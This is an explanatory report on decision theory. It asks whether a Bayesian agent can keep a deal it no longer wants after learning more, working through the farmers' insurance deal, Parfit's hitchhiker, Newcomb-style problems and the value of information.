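# Can a Bayesian agent keep a deal that it no longer wants after learning more?

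## What is the problem with a deal that one side no longer wants?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know how things will turn out. An agent is anything that has aims and chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a machine. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and takes the option that does best on average, judged by its own probabilities and aims.

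An agent that always does what looks best at the time can have trouble with deals. In a deal, each side accepts a possible later loss in return for what the other side, the counterparty, does. An insurer collects premiums for years and then has to pay for a fire. A borrower has to repay money that she has already spent. Both had good reasons to sign, but those reasons are in the past when the payment is due, and such an agent will then look for a way out. Courts and concern for reputation usually prevent it from backing out. Without them, a counterparty who foresees the problem will refuse the deal, and both sides will lose an agreement they wanted.

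### Probability, utility and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core rules for degrees of belief. Both apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. The first rule is that the agent's degrees of belief in these possibilities are never negative and sum to 1, which makes them probabilities. The second is that when the agent gets new evidence, it sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If one remaining possibility was twice as likely as another, it still is. This step is called updating, or conditionalisation. The probabilities before it are the agent's prior, and the ones after it are the posterior.

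Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability if the agent does A:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, she would rank the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared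 with 4.

Suppose that in the first version the 0.6 consists of 0.3 for a downpour and 0.3 for drizzle, which she hates equally, and that a reliable forecast will settle whether there will be a downpour just before she sets out. The forecast rules out a downpour. Drizzle and dry weather had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, which rescale to 3/7 and 4/7. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 4/7 × 10, or about 5.7, so she leaves it. The forecast has changed her probabilities but not her likes and dislikes.

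She could have worked this out the night before by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. "Take the umbrella if the forecast is for a downpour, otherwise leave it" has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.5, better than always taking it or always leaving it. When the forecast arrives, she still wants to do what the policy prescribes. Her plan is best both ex ante (judged before the relevant information has arrived) and ex post (judged after it has). A plan that remains best at every later point of choice is dynamically consistent. The walker's plan has this property without any extra effort on her part, but a Bayesian agent's plan may not always have it.

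### The farmers' deal

Two farmers know that exactly one of their crops will fail. Neither has any idea which, so both give each crop a 1/2 probability of failing. A good crop brings in 100 and a failed one 0, and each farmer's utility is the square root of income.

The square root reflects Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 argument that each further coin is worth less to a person the richer she already is. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man would sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper would not. Square-root utility gives the same result. Someone whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if she keeps the money and an expected utility of about 71 if she buys the ticket, while a millionaire's expected utility rises slightly if she buys it.

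Without a deal, each farmer has an expected utility of 1/2 × √100 + 1/2 × √0 = 5. If they agree that whoever has the good crop will hand over half, each is sure of an income of 50, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Average income is 50 either way, so the whole gain comes from removing the risk. A sure income of 25 would also give a utility of 5, so the deal is as good for each farmer as doubling a safe income from 25 to 50. Each farmer expects to be better off by her own measure, so this conclusion doesn't require comparing one farmer's happiness with the other's.

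Then the harvest comes in, and the first farmer's crop is the good one. She updates the probability that her own crop fails from 1/2 to 0. She gets 7.07 if she shares and 10 if she walks away. Her neighbour had agreed to share with her if her crop failed, and it didn't, so she will receive nothing in return. Given what she now knows, keeping the deal would simply lose her 2.93.

| First farmer's utility | Her crop fails | Her crop succeeds | Expected, before the harvest |
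| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Whoever is lucky shares | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Only the neighbour would share | 7.07 | 10 | 8.54 |

She would like the last row best, even in advance, but a neighbour who foresaw it would refuse the deal, because he would expect 1/2 × √50, about 3.54, and would do better without it. Before the harvest, the deal attracted her because her willingness to give away half her crop in one state of the world secured the neighbour's willingness to do the same in the other. After the harvest, she knows that she is in the state where she has to give.

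Nobody tricked her. She knew that she had an even chance of ending up in this position, and so did her neighbour. If both reason as she does, they can predict before the harvest that the lucky one will break the deal. Their agreement then has no effect, and they are back at 5 each.

Statisticians meet a relative of this problem. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) concerns decision-makers who choose, before seeing any data, a rule for what to do with each possible result, and it argues that in many realistic settings reasonable researchers and policymakers may want to depart from their own rule once they have the data. (The paper reserves "ex post" for the moment when no uncertainty of any kind remains, and uses "interim" for the stage at which the data are in but the truth is still open. For the farmers the distinction is idle, since the harvest settles everything.)

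The example is deliberately simple. There is a single harvest, no court will enforce the agreement, nobody else will hear about it, and the farmers care only about income. Expected utility theory doesn't require that last assumption, since a person's utilities can include the welfare of others or a dislike of breaking her word. A farmer who would rather lose 2.93 than break a promise would share. The puzzle arises only when such motives are absent or too weak to make her share.

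### Parfit's hitchhiker

An older example about two farmers shows that a deal can fail even when neither side learns anything new. In *Treatise III*, David Hume imagined two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would benefit from working together on the first farmer's field today and on the second's tomorrow. But once the first farmer has his corn in, a day's work on his neighbour's land would take effort and gain him nothing. The second farmer expects this and stays at home, the weather turns, and both lose their harvests because they don't trust each other.

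Hume thought that people invented promises to solve this problem. Someone who says "I promise" faces the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks his word, which gives him a new, selfish reason to keep it. This is surely much of why real agreements hold. But it works only when there will be further dealings and losing trust would be worse for him than keeping his word.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a modern thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the two sides have no further dealings. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to town if he pays her once they get there. He has no money with him, and she will have no way to make him pay. She will take him only if she believes that he would pay. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume that the payment is $1,000, that death in the desert is as bad for the man as losing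 $1,000,000, and that the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

This is a very good offer for him while he is in the desert. Once he reaches the town, he is safe, nothing he does at the cash machine can put him back in the desert, and paying would only make him $1,000 poorer. If he never does what he expects to be worse for himself, he won't pay. He can work that out while still in the desert, so he cannot honestly say that he will pay, and the driver sees this and leaves without him.

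The man can't simply decide in the desert to pay, even though his life depends on it, because deciding to do something takes at least some belief that one will do it. He knows how he will reason in town, and wishing that he would reason differently doesn't change that. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, also stops him from just convincing himself for the moment that he will pay. The driver can ask follow-up questions, such as whether the man is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will probably think another in the city.

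Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the result is the same under both standard versions of expected utility theory. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it brings about, and paying brings about nothing good. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how welcome the news of it would be, and a man who already knows he is in town would not welcome the news that he is $1,000 poorer. Under either theory he would keep the money, so he stays in the desert.

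The driver is a predictor, a party that acts on a forecast of what the agent would do. Yudkowsky points out that she has an ordinary motive, which is that she wants her money and does not want to chase it through a small claims court. Many other predictors in this literature are fantastic beings with unexplained motives. Even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, being a man who would pay can raise the agent's chance of rescue by enough to be worth $1,000.

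### Three reasons for no longer wanting a deal

The lucky farmer wants out because she has learned at harvest that the danger the deal protected her against has passed her by. The hitchhiker and the first of Hume's farmers want out mainly because they have already received their benefit and no later act can undo it. The two reasons overlap. The hitchhiker has also learned something (that the driver believed him), and the lucky farmer has in a sense already had her benefit, if one counts the protection she enjoyed until the harvest. But the lucky farmer's payment fell due because of the weather, which has no connection with what sort of person she is, while the hitchhiker's fell due because of the driver's opinion of what he would do in town.

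A third reason is a change of tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, each time a contribution comes due, would rather spend the money on one more small indulgence. Like other people and animals, she gives more weight to a reward the nearer it is. She prefers the larger, later reward when both are far off, but her preference reverses as the smaller, earlier one gets close. Her valuation of the same two outcomes has changed, though she may have learned nothing and hasn't received anything yet. The economist Robert Strotz studied this kind of conflict between earlier and later selves in the 1950s, and much of the writing on self-control concerns it.

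One way to tell the cases apart is to ask the agent to rank complete outcomes before and after the change of mind. The saver's ranking changes because she now wants something else. The lucky farmer's ranking stays the same: an income of 100 is worth 10 to her, 50 is worth 7.07, and nothing is worth 0. Even with a full barn, she will agree that the deal was a good one and that she would make it again next year. The hitchhiker likewise thinks in town, as he did in the desert, that being alive and $1,000 poorer is far better than being dead. The farmer and the hitchhiker still want what they always wanted, but they get less of it because others can predict how they will act. That is why this report covers new information and benefits already received, but not changed tastes.

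So something other than the agent's values must have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into three components: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule for combining the two. The farmer's utility function did not change, but her probability function did, with the chance of failure falling from one half to zero. She still uses the same rule, but she now applies it with the new probabilities to a single act (handing over 50 or not), whereas before the harvest she applied it to an arrangement that covered both possible outcomes.

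The question is which part of its reasoning, if any, the agent could hold fixed so that the deal survives. The farmer might try to keep her old probabilities, either by not looking at the fields or by looking and declining to update. She might let her beliefs change but arrange before the harvest that she can't back out. She might treat the fact that she agreed as a reason that still counts afterwards. Or she might believe everything the harvest has taught her and still follow whichever policy scored best by the probabilities she started with. All of these may fail. Perhaps a rational farmer with a full barn walks away, and two such farmers who cannot trust each other with half a crop are unlucky in their circumstances rather than mistaken.

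## When does learning turn an agent against its own plan?

Learning usually doesn't turn an agent against its own plan. The walker chose her umbrella policy the night before, and when the forecast came she still wanted to follow it. Any Bayesian agent that meets a few conditions will likewise still want to follow its plan after learning more. A little algebra shows why, and also shows what goes wrong with a deal.

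### Why updating is usually harmless

Call an agent updateful if it chooses each action by expected utility under its posterior. Let π be a policy and π(o) the action that the agent takes under it after observation o. The policy's expected utility is

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o)

with one term for every observation. P(o) is the prior probability of observing o, and EU(π(o) | o) is the expected utility of the action by the agent's posterior after o. For the walker there are two terms, 0.3 × 5 for a forecast of a downpour and about 0.7 × 5.71 for a forecast without one, and they add up to 5.5, as before.

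Each action appears in exactly one term of the sum. If the walker changes what she does when the forecast rules out a downpour, the downpour term doesn't change. So she maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately, which means taking the action with the highest expected utility given o. An updateful agent already chooses this way after observing o, so acting on the posterior after each observation produces a policy that has the highest expected utility under the prior.

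*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, sets out a proof that Peter M. Brown published in 1976. When an agent learns o, conditionalisation gives each world w compatible with o the new probability P(w)/P(o). Weighting the expected value after each possible o by P(o) cancels the division, so the weighted values add up to exactly the prior expectation. Brown concluded that an agent who has to decide in advance how to revise her beliefs can never expect to do better than by conditionalising. This argument is closely related to the theorem that free information never hurts. If the walker ignored a forecast without a downpour and kept believing that the chance of rain was 0.6, she would carry the umbrella every time, and her policy would be worth 5 instead of 5.5.

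The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The agent has the same utilities after the observation as before it.
- The agent updates by conditionalisation.
- The probability of each observation does not depend on the agent's policy.
- What happens after one observation does not depend on what the agent would have done after another.

The saver who keeps spending her pension contributions violates the assumption of fixed utilities. The lucky farmer and the hitchhiker have fixed utilities and update correctly. Their trouble comes from the two assumptions that Brown's proof makes about the world. It assumes that the possible worlds have one fixed set of probabilities, and that the utility in each world depends only on the act that the agent performs there. Both are easy to miss because they are built into the notation. They hold for weather, since the walker's plan to leave her umbrella at home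 doesn't make rain more likely, but the proof doesn't cover cases in which somebody responds to what the agent would do.

### What a deal does to the sum

A counterparty is exactly such a somebody. In the farmers' deal, the chance of a good crop is 1/2 whatever the first farmer intends. But what she receives if her crop fails depends on what her neighbour expects her to do if it succeeds. Suppose that he reads her perfectly and will keep his own side. Under the policy of sharing, each of her two terms is 1/2 × 7.07, or about 3.54. If she switches to keeping a good crop for herself, the good-crop term rises to 5 and the failed-crop term falls from 3.54 to 0. At harvest she sees the gain and has already ruled out the branch that contains the loss. (Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about a predictor and a coin, has the same structure.)

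The hitchhiker has something to decide after only one observation, that he is in town. Here the probability of making the observation depends on his policy. Let V be the value of being rescued and c the price, still 1,000,000 and 1,000, and count being left in the desert as 0. Suppose that the driver's forecast is right with probability q, whichever sort of man he is. Then

payer: q(V − c)

non-payer: (1 − q)V

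and paying is the better policy if q > V/(2V − c) = 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

| Chance that the driver is right | Expected by a payer | Expected by a non-payer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 499,500 | 500,000 |
| 0.51 | 509,490 | 490,000 |
| 0.70 | 699,300 | 300,000 |
| 0.99 | 989,010 | 10,000 |
| 1.00 | 999,000 | 0 |

At the cash machine, the driver's accuracy, q, no longer affects the hitchhiker's decision, because paying costs him 1,000 whether the driver is always right or tosses a coin. His policy determined whether his chance of arriving was q or 1 − q, but once he updates on having arrived, he treats that chance as 1 under either policy.

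*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a driver who is right 70% of the time. It counts death as −1,000,000 instead of counting rescue as a gain, so a payer expects −300,700 and a non-payer −700,000, but the gap of 399,300 is the same as in the table. With this driver, paying is the better policy at any price up to about 571,000. Parfit's own version, which the blog post *reasons and persons what is self* (2013) quotes, uses the extreme value of q, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives the stranded man away when he lies.

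The man's reason to pay depends on how much more often the driver rescues payers than non-payers, and a single number for her accuracy doesn't show this. A driver who picks up everybody, for example, is right about every payer she meets but gives nobody a reason to pay. In general, paying is the better policy if a payer's chance of rescue is more than V/(V − c) times a non-payer's, which here means about 1.001 times.

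The farmers' deal requires more accurate prediction than the hitchhiker's, because it is worth less to the first farmer relative to what she could gain by cheating. Suppose the neighbour makes the deal only if he expects her to share, and is right about her with probability q. A farmer who would share gets 7.07 if he trusts her and 5 if he doesn't. A farmer who would keep a good crop gets 8.54 if he wrongly trusts her and 5 otherwise. Sharing is the better policy only if q exceeds about 0.63.

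Philosophers mostly study this kind of dependence through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, a policy of taking one box yields $750,000 on average and a policy of taking both yields $251,000 (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*). Yet once the boxes are in front of her, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. If the opaque box is made transparent too, the agent can see the million before she chooses, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the hitchhiker's problem. They find it odd that people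 who would pay the driver would also take both visible boxes, and suspect that the difference lies in how vividly each story describes the money or the desert.

Cooper and colleagues also give a general model of such problems. The agent picks a policy, a "dependence function" turns that policy into the policies of other parts of the environment, and events then unfold from there. In this setting the expected utility of a policy becomes

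EU(π) = Σ P_π(o) × EU_π(o)

where both factors depend on the whole of π. The agent can still compute the best policy. What it can no longer do is find that policy by improving one term at a time. In one experiment, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning program faced a version of Newcomb's problem with imperfect predictors and consistently found the best policy, which changed from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passed 0.55. (With the standard layout of prizes, that threshold means that the sure prize is a tenth of the uncertain one. With Nozick's prizes it would be 0.5005.)

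All these calculations need the chance that the predictor is right about this particular agent, given what she does, but an agent usually knows only the predictor's overall record. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) proves that the two are equal if the agent's prior has a certain symmetry and she regards all the ways in which the predictor could have achieved his record as equally likely. An agent who knows that she is unusual can't assume this. It also matters what "in advance" means. Cooper and colleagues note that if a predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, an agent who considers only what her choices cause will see no point, at any time after her birth, in committing herself to take one box. The hitchhiker, by contrast, can still hope to affect what the driver sees.

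### The same problem in economics, and on a motorway

An agent can turn against its own plan even when nobody reads its mind and nothing is uncertain. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) consider a government with a fixed, agreed objective that knows exactly what its policies do. It would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. But once houses stand there, the best policy is to build dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build there. Patents work the same way. Once somebody has invented something, it is most efficient to let everybody copy it, but a government known to reason like that would get few inventions.

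In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, a government that decides afresh tomorrow takes as given whatever people have done today. It therefore ignores how expectations of tomorrow's policy affect today's decisions. Its choice is best only if that effect is zero or doesn't matter to the objective. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers all the future consequences of what it does, so it isn't being short-sighted. Their argument holds even if the public can only partly predict policy, just as partial predictability was enough for the hitchhiker.

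A similar reversal can happen with no other party involved. In a 1997 example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, an absent-minded driver must leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, but when he sees an exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. If he can't randomise, his best plan is to drive on, which is worth 1, because a plan to leave would take him off at the first exit. But when he follows this plan and sees an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2.

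The driver's chance of being at the second exit depends on what he does at the first, so his observations are not independent of his policy. Milano and Perea (2024) restore the independence in one of the two treatments of the case in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. Their driver is uncertain at which exits, if any, his attention will lapse, and his plan doesn't affect where it does. When he sees an exit, he learns only that he isn't absent-minded at both. If he were, he would end up at the motel whatever he planned, so ruling this out gives him no reason to change his plan. This treatment changes the story slightly, because an absent-minded driver now misses the exit instead of seeing it and forgetting it. Still, the conflict disappears when the dependence is removed, which suggests that the dependence caused it.

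### Agents who don't maximise expected utility

So far the agent has weighted the value of every outcome by its probability and added up the results. Many people don't do this, and learning more can turn them against their own plans even in a situation like the walker's, where nobody responds to what they would do.

*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) adapts an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball and will announce whether it is green. The agent wins 1 if it is green, and otherwise bets on amber or blue and wins 1 if she is right. She is averse to ambiguity, meaning she dislikes unknown probabilities, and judges each bet by its expected payoff under the least favourable mixture.

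In advance, a plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on amber wins if the ball is amber or green, and for all she knows there are no green balls, so she values it at 1/3 and plans to bet on blue. Then she hears that the ball isn't green. There may be no blue balls, so a bet on blue is now worth 0 to her. Amber has a probability of at least 1/3, so she bets on amber instead.

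Blue was attractive because the prize for green made up for its weakness, and she now knows that the ball isn't green. Her position is a bit like the farmer's, since part of the plan's merit lay in a branch that the agent has left. But here nobody made anything depend on her choice. For an expected-utility maximiser, the prize for green would add the same amount to both plans, so it couldn't affect which was better. L. J. Savage made this an axiom, known as P2 or the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result in some event, that result doesn't affect which act is preferred.

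The agent can foresee the reversal, and it makes her worse off. Suppose that before the draw she could instead choose a safe option that pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green. She values this at 1/2 and would prefer to bet on blue, which she values at 2/3. But she knows that she would actually bet on amber, which she values at 1/3, so she takes the safe option.

The problem also arises when the probabilities are known. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, a ball is drawn from an urn with balls numbered 1 to 100, and the agent gets $1 million if the number is above 11. If it is 11 or below, she can take $1 million or a gamble that pays $5 million unless the number is 1, in which case she gets nothing. Beforehand, she prefers to plan on taking the million, because she values certainty and the plan as a whole guarantees her $1 million. If she then learns that the number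 is 11 or below, she prefers to gamble.

Mark Machina, quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), argues that calling such people irrational begs the question, because their critics assume that an agent should ignore branches she didn't reach, which is what these people reject. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) retells Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but thinks it fairest to toss a coin. Abigail wins. Benjamin objects that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. She sensibly refuses, because he has already had his chance.

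The mother gives weight to something that could have happened and didn't. The lucky farmer can't use this defence as long as she cares only about income. The defence also has a practical drawback, because an agent who doesn't follow expected utility may have to keep track of every outcome she once risked, and even of what she would have chosen in situations that never arose. Under expected utility, as Wakker explains, she can forget what might have been and still follow her original plan.

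A similar conflict arises in statistics. The regret of a decision rule is how far it falls short of the best available rule, given the true state of the world. A minimax-regret rule makes the largest possible regret as small as possible, and it requires no prior. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park apply such a rule to a trial in which the old treatment worked for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. The rule picks the treatment whose successes exceed half its patients by the larger number, which is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one. So a doctor who had committed to the rule would have to prescribe the treatment that worked 55% of the time instead of the one that worked 99% of the time.

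She could justify that only with a prior that assigns probability 1 to a difference of about 0.023 between the success rates. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019. Lim and Park's setting assigns patients by fair coin flips, which would almost never produce this trial's groups of 1,000 and 100. But when they simulated trials with independent assignment and compared the rule with an ordinary statistical test, they found that the same kind of disagreement had a non-negligible probability, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

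Here the plan itself looks foolish. The doctor's rule was a poor guide to begin with, whereas the hitchhiker who pays gives up $1,000 under a policy that he was right to want. Lim and Park propose to repair the rule by making it a sum over possible results again. The decision-maker chooses how to judge an action after each result, for instance by its worst case within a confidence region, and averages these judgements using her probabilities for the results. She doesn't need probabilities for the underlying truth. Since each action again affects only its own term in the sum, she wants the same actions before and after seeing the data.

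### Plans that causal decision theorists abandon

The remaining cases concern causal decision theory, and in them the agent learns nothing about the world between making the plan and carrying it out. Arif Ahmed, a critic of that theory, devised the original case, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz added a coin to it in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*.

An agent faces a variant of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that one. She can take only the opaque box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees which of these she chooses, but not how the coin lands. Before she sees the contents, she must bet on whether the predictor was right about the number of boxes she takes. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

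| Plan | Payoff if the predictor expected one box | Payoff if the predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet on "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet on "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet on "wrong" | 175 | −25 |
| Coin, bet on "right" (average) | 75 | −25 |
| Coin, bet on "wrong" (average) | 125 | 25 |

Suppose she could settle the whole plan at once. A causal decision theorist treats the prediction as fixed, but her opinion about what it was depends on what she intends to do. If she plans to bet on "wrong" and take both boxes, she concludes that the predictor predicted that she would take both, and then taking one would be better. If she plans to make the same bet but take one box, she concludes that he predicted one, and then taking both would be better. The only plan that still looks best once she has settled on it is to toss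 the coin and bet on "wrong", which is worth $75 on average.

Suppose instead that she chooses one step at a time. If she takes one box, she is sure that the predictor foresaw it, so she will bet on "right". Knowing this in advance, she can take one box and expect $125. Schwarz favours a version of causal decision theory in which the agent picks the best of the options that look best once chosen, and this version has her take one box and bet on "right". So she won't carry out the only plan she could rationally adopt, even though her beliefs about the world and her desires stay the same throughout. Oddly, she also does better when she can't settle everything at once, and Schwarz advises her not to bind her later choice even if she can.

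An earlier post on the same blog, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, explains the mismatch by what the agent controls. At the first step she controls only how many boxes she takes, and she has to treat her later bet like someone else's act. Two prisoners who inform on each other would both have done better by keeping quiet, but neither could bring that about alone. A person at two different times may be in the same position. Choosing a plan is then a different problem from choosing its parts, and the two may have different answers. An evidential decision theorist would have no difficulty with this example, since taking one box and betting on "right" is best for her whether she chooses the whole plan or each part separately. But her theory doesn't solve the problem in general, because she too refuses to pay the driver.

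A more permissive causal decision theory lets an agent choose any option that still looks best once chosen. It also avoids the problem in the example, because it allows her to toss the coin and bet on "wrong". Schwarz shows that this works generally under some further assumptions, mainly that the agent can tell what she would do later. Under his own preferred version, an agent may even start on a plan and then drop it. In a case he calls Two Buttons, the only plan she can settle on is to press both buttons, for $10. But once she has pressed the first, stopping there also looks best if she intends it, and she stops because the predictor will then have wired the buttons to pay her $12.

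She gains by that, but the agent loses in a case that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow raised in the comments. She picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box that she will end up with, $100 in the next one in that order, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Whatever she thinks the predictor foresaw, swapping looks $40 better than staying, so she pays $60 for an empty box that she could have picked for free at the start. Schwarz replied that no first choice is rational here, since every box looks worse than another as soon as she settles on it. In his view, she can only remain undecided or randomise, and finding out which box she ended up with then counts as new information, which his principles exclude. He conceded that the case was "still worrying".

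## Can an agent protect a deal by refusing to learn, or refusing to believe?

The lucky farmer turned against her deal when she learned about her harvest. She might have kept the deal by not looking in the barn, or by looking and keeping her earlier beliefs. People often avoid information, but hardly anyone can see a full barn and still believe there is an even chance that it's empty. The case for learning also counts against both refusals, and it is very strong when an agent has no one else to deal with.

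### Free information never hurts an agent on her own

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who must pick one of several acts never expects to do worse by making a free observation first. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let a* be the act she would choose without looking. Its expected utility is the average of what it is worth after each possible observation o:

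EU(a*) = Σ P(o) × EU(a* | o)

If she looks, she takes whichever act is best given what she has seen, so she expects

Σ P(o) × max EU(a | o)

where the maximum is over all the acts a. Since a* is still one of those acts, the best act after o is at least as good as a* after o. Each term of the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term of the first. Looking is strictly better if some observation that she thinks possible would make another act better than a*.

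In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) gives an example with two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so an agent who knows nothing more would lose 50 cents on average and should keep her money. But one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. If she hears an accurate weather report first, she can bet on the likelier winner and expect to gain 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2, or 25 cents.

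The proof assumes that looking changes only her beliefs, so that every act stays available and is worth what it was before. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of a reader who learns who the villain is and can no longer enjoy the crime novel. In a stranger example, an agent must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has nothing to do with the boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if he expected her to look, and $2 in the white box if he expected her not to. She thinks both equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she does look, she concludes that he predicted it and takes the black box, which by her earlier probabilities is worth only 50 cents, so a causal decision theorist should not look.

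### News that destroys a deal

Suppose for the moment that a court would enforce the farmers' deal once they had signed it, but that somebody announces which crop has failed before they sign. The farmer with the good crop then has nothing to insure against, so she won't sign. If the farmers know that the announcement is coming, each expects only 5, the same as without a deal, instead of 7.07.

For each of them, the loss is as bad as having a safe income cut from 50 to 25, so each would give up to 25 to keep the news from coming out.

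Good's proof fails here because a* is no longer available after the observation. Before the news, the farmer's best act is to sign, but the deal also needs the other party's signature. Once the news is announced, one of them will refuse, whatever the news is.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considers people who own claims to corn that pay out in different states of the world. If they are risk-averse and can only trade what they have, they would pay an outsider who knew the outcome to keep quiet until they had finished trading. He stresses that a private tip, by contrast, can benefit the person who gets it. In his numerical example, where everybody starts with the same holdings, a tip about next year's state raises one person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 if nobody else hears it. If everybody hears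 it, prices move at once and they all stay at 9.54.

The same contrast appears with the farmers, with one complication.

| Who has seen the harvest before signing | First farmer's expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 7.07 |
| Both farmers | 5 |
| Only the first farmer, and her neighbour doesn't suspect it | 8.54 |
| Only the first farmer, and her neighbour knows that she has looked | 5 |

If she looks in secret, she signs when her crop has failed and finds an excuse when it hasn't. But if her neighbour knows that she has looked, he can infer from her willingness to sign that her crop is the bad one and his is good, so he refuses. To protect the deal, she must stay ignorant and he must be able to see that she is.

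Early news can also be useful. Suppose a farmer who heard in time that her crop would fail could plant something else. If the second crop brought in more than about 17, both farmers would be better off with the news and no deal than with the deal and no news. *The Two Faces of Information*, a 2021 working paper, models both effects together. Public information helps people protect themselves against a shock, but it makes it harder for them to insure one another. Where mutual insurance is the better protection, even free and precise information leaves society worse off. The farmers would do best to sign first and hear the news afterwards, provided the deal still held.

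### Not looking after the deal is made

Hirshleifer found that once people have traded, they no longer have any net reason to want or fear such news. This result depends on his model's assumption that everybody honours the claims they have sold. Without a court to enforce those claims, the harm comes instead from news that arrives after signing.

Staying ignorant until the deal is settled would not by itself let the farmers keep it. Under their original deal, the lucky one pays the unlucky one, so somebody has to find out which is which. They could reword it so that each hands over half of whatever is in their barn, unseen. But suppose the first farmer hasn't looked and expects her neighbour's half to arrive whatever she does. She gets 7.07 if she hands over her own half and expects 8.54 if she keeps it. She would therefore break the deal even without knowing whether she is the lucky one,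 because she can still see that his payment no longer depends on hers.

They would have to exchange their sealed halves at the same moment, so that neither gets anything by holding back. A farmer who hasn't looked then compares 7.07 with 5 and goes through with it. Even so, each would like to peek beforehand. By peeking, and then swapping only if her own crop had failed, she could get the 8.54 of the table's third row. A promise not to look is thus as tempting to break as the promise to share was, unless each can watch the other's barn. (They could also have a third party empty both barns and return half the total to each. But then the deal would hold because the choice was out of their hands, and they could look as much as they liked.)

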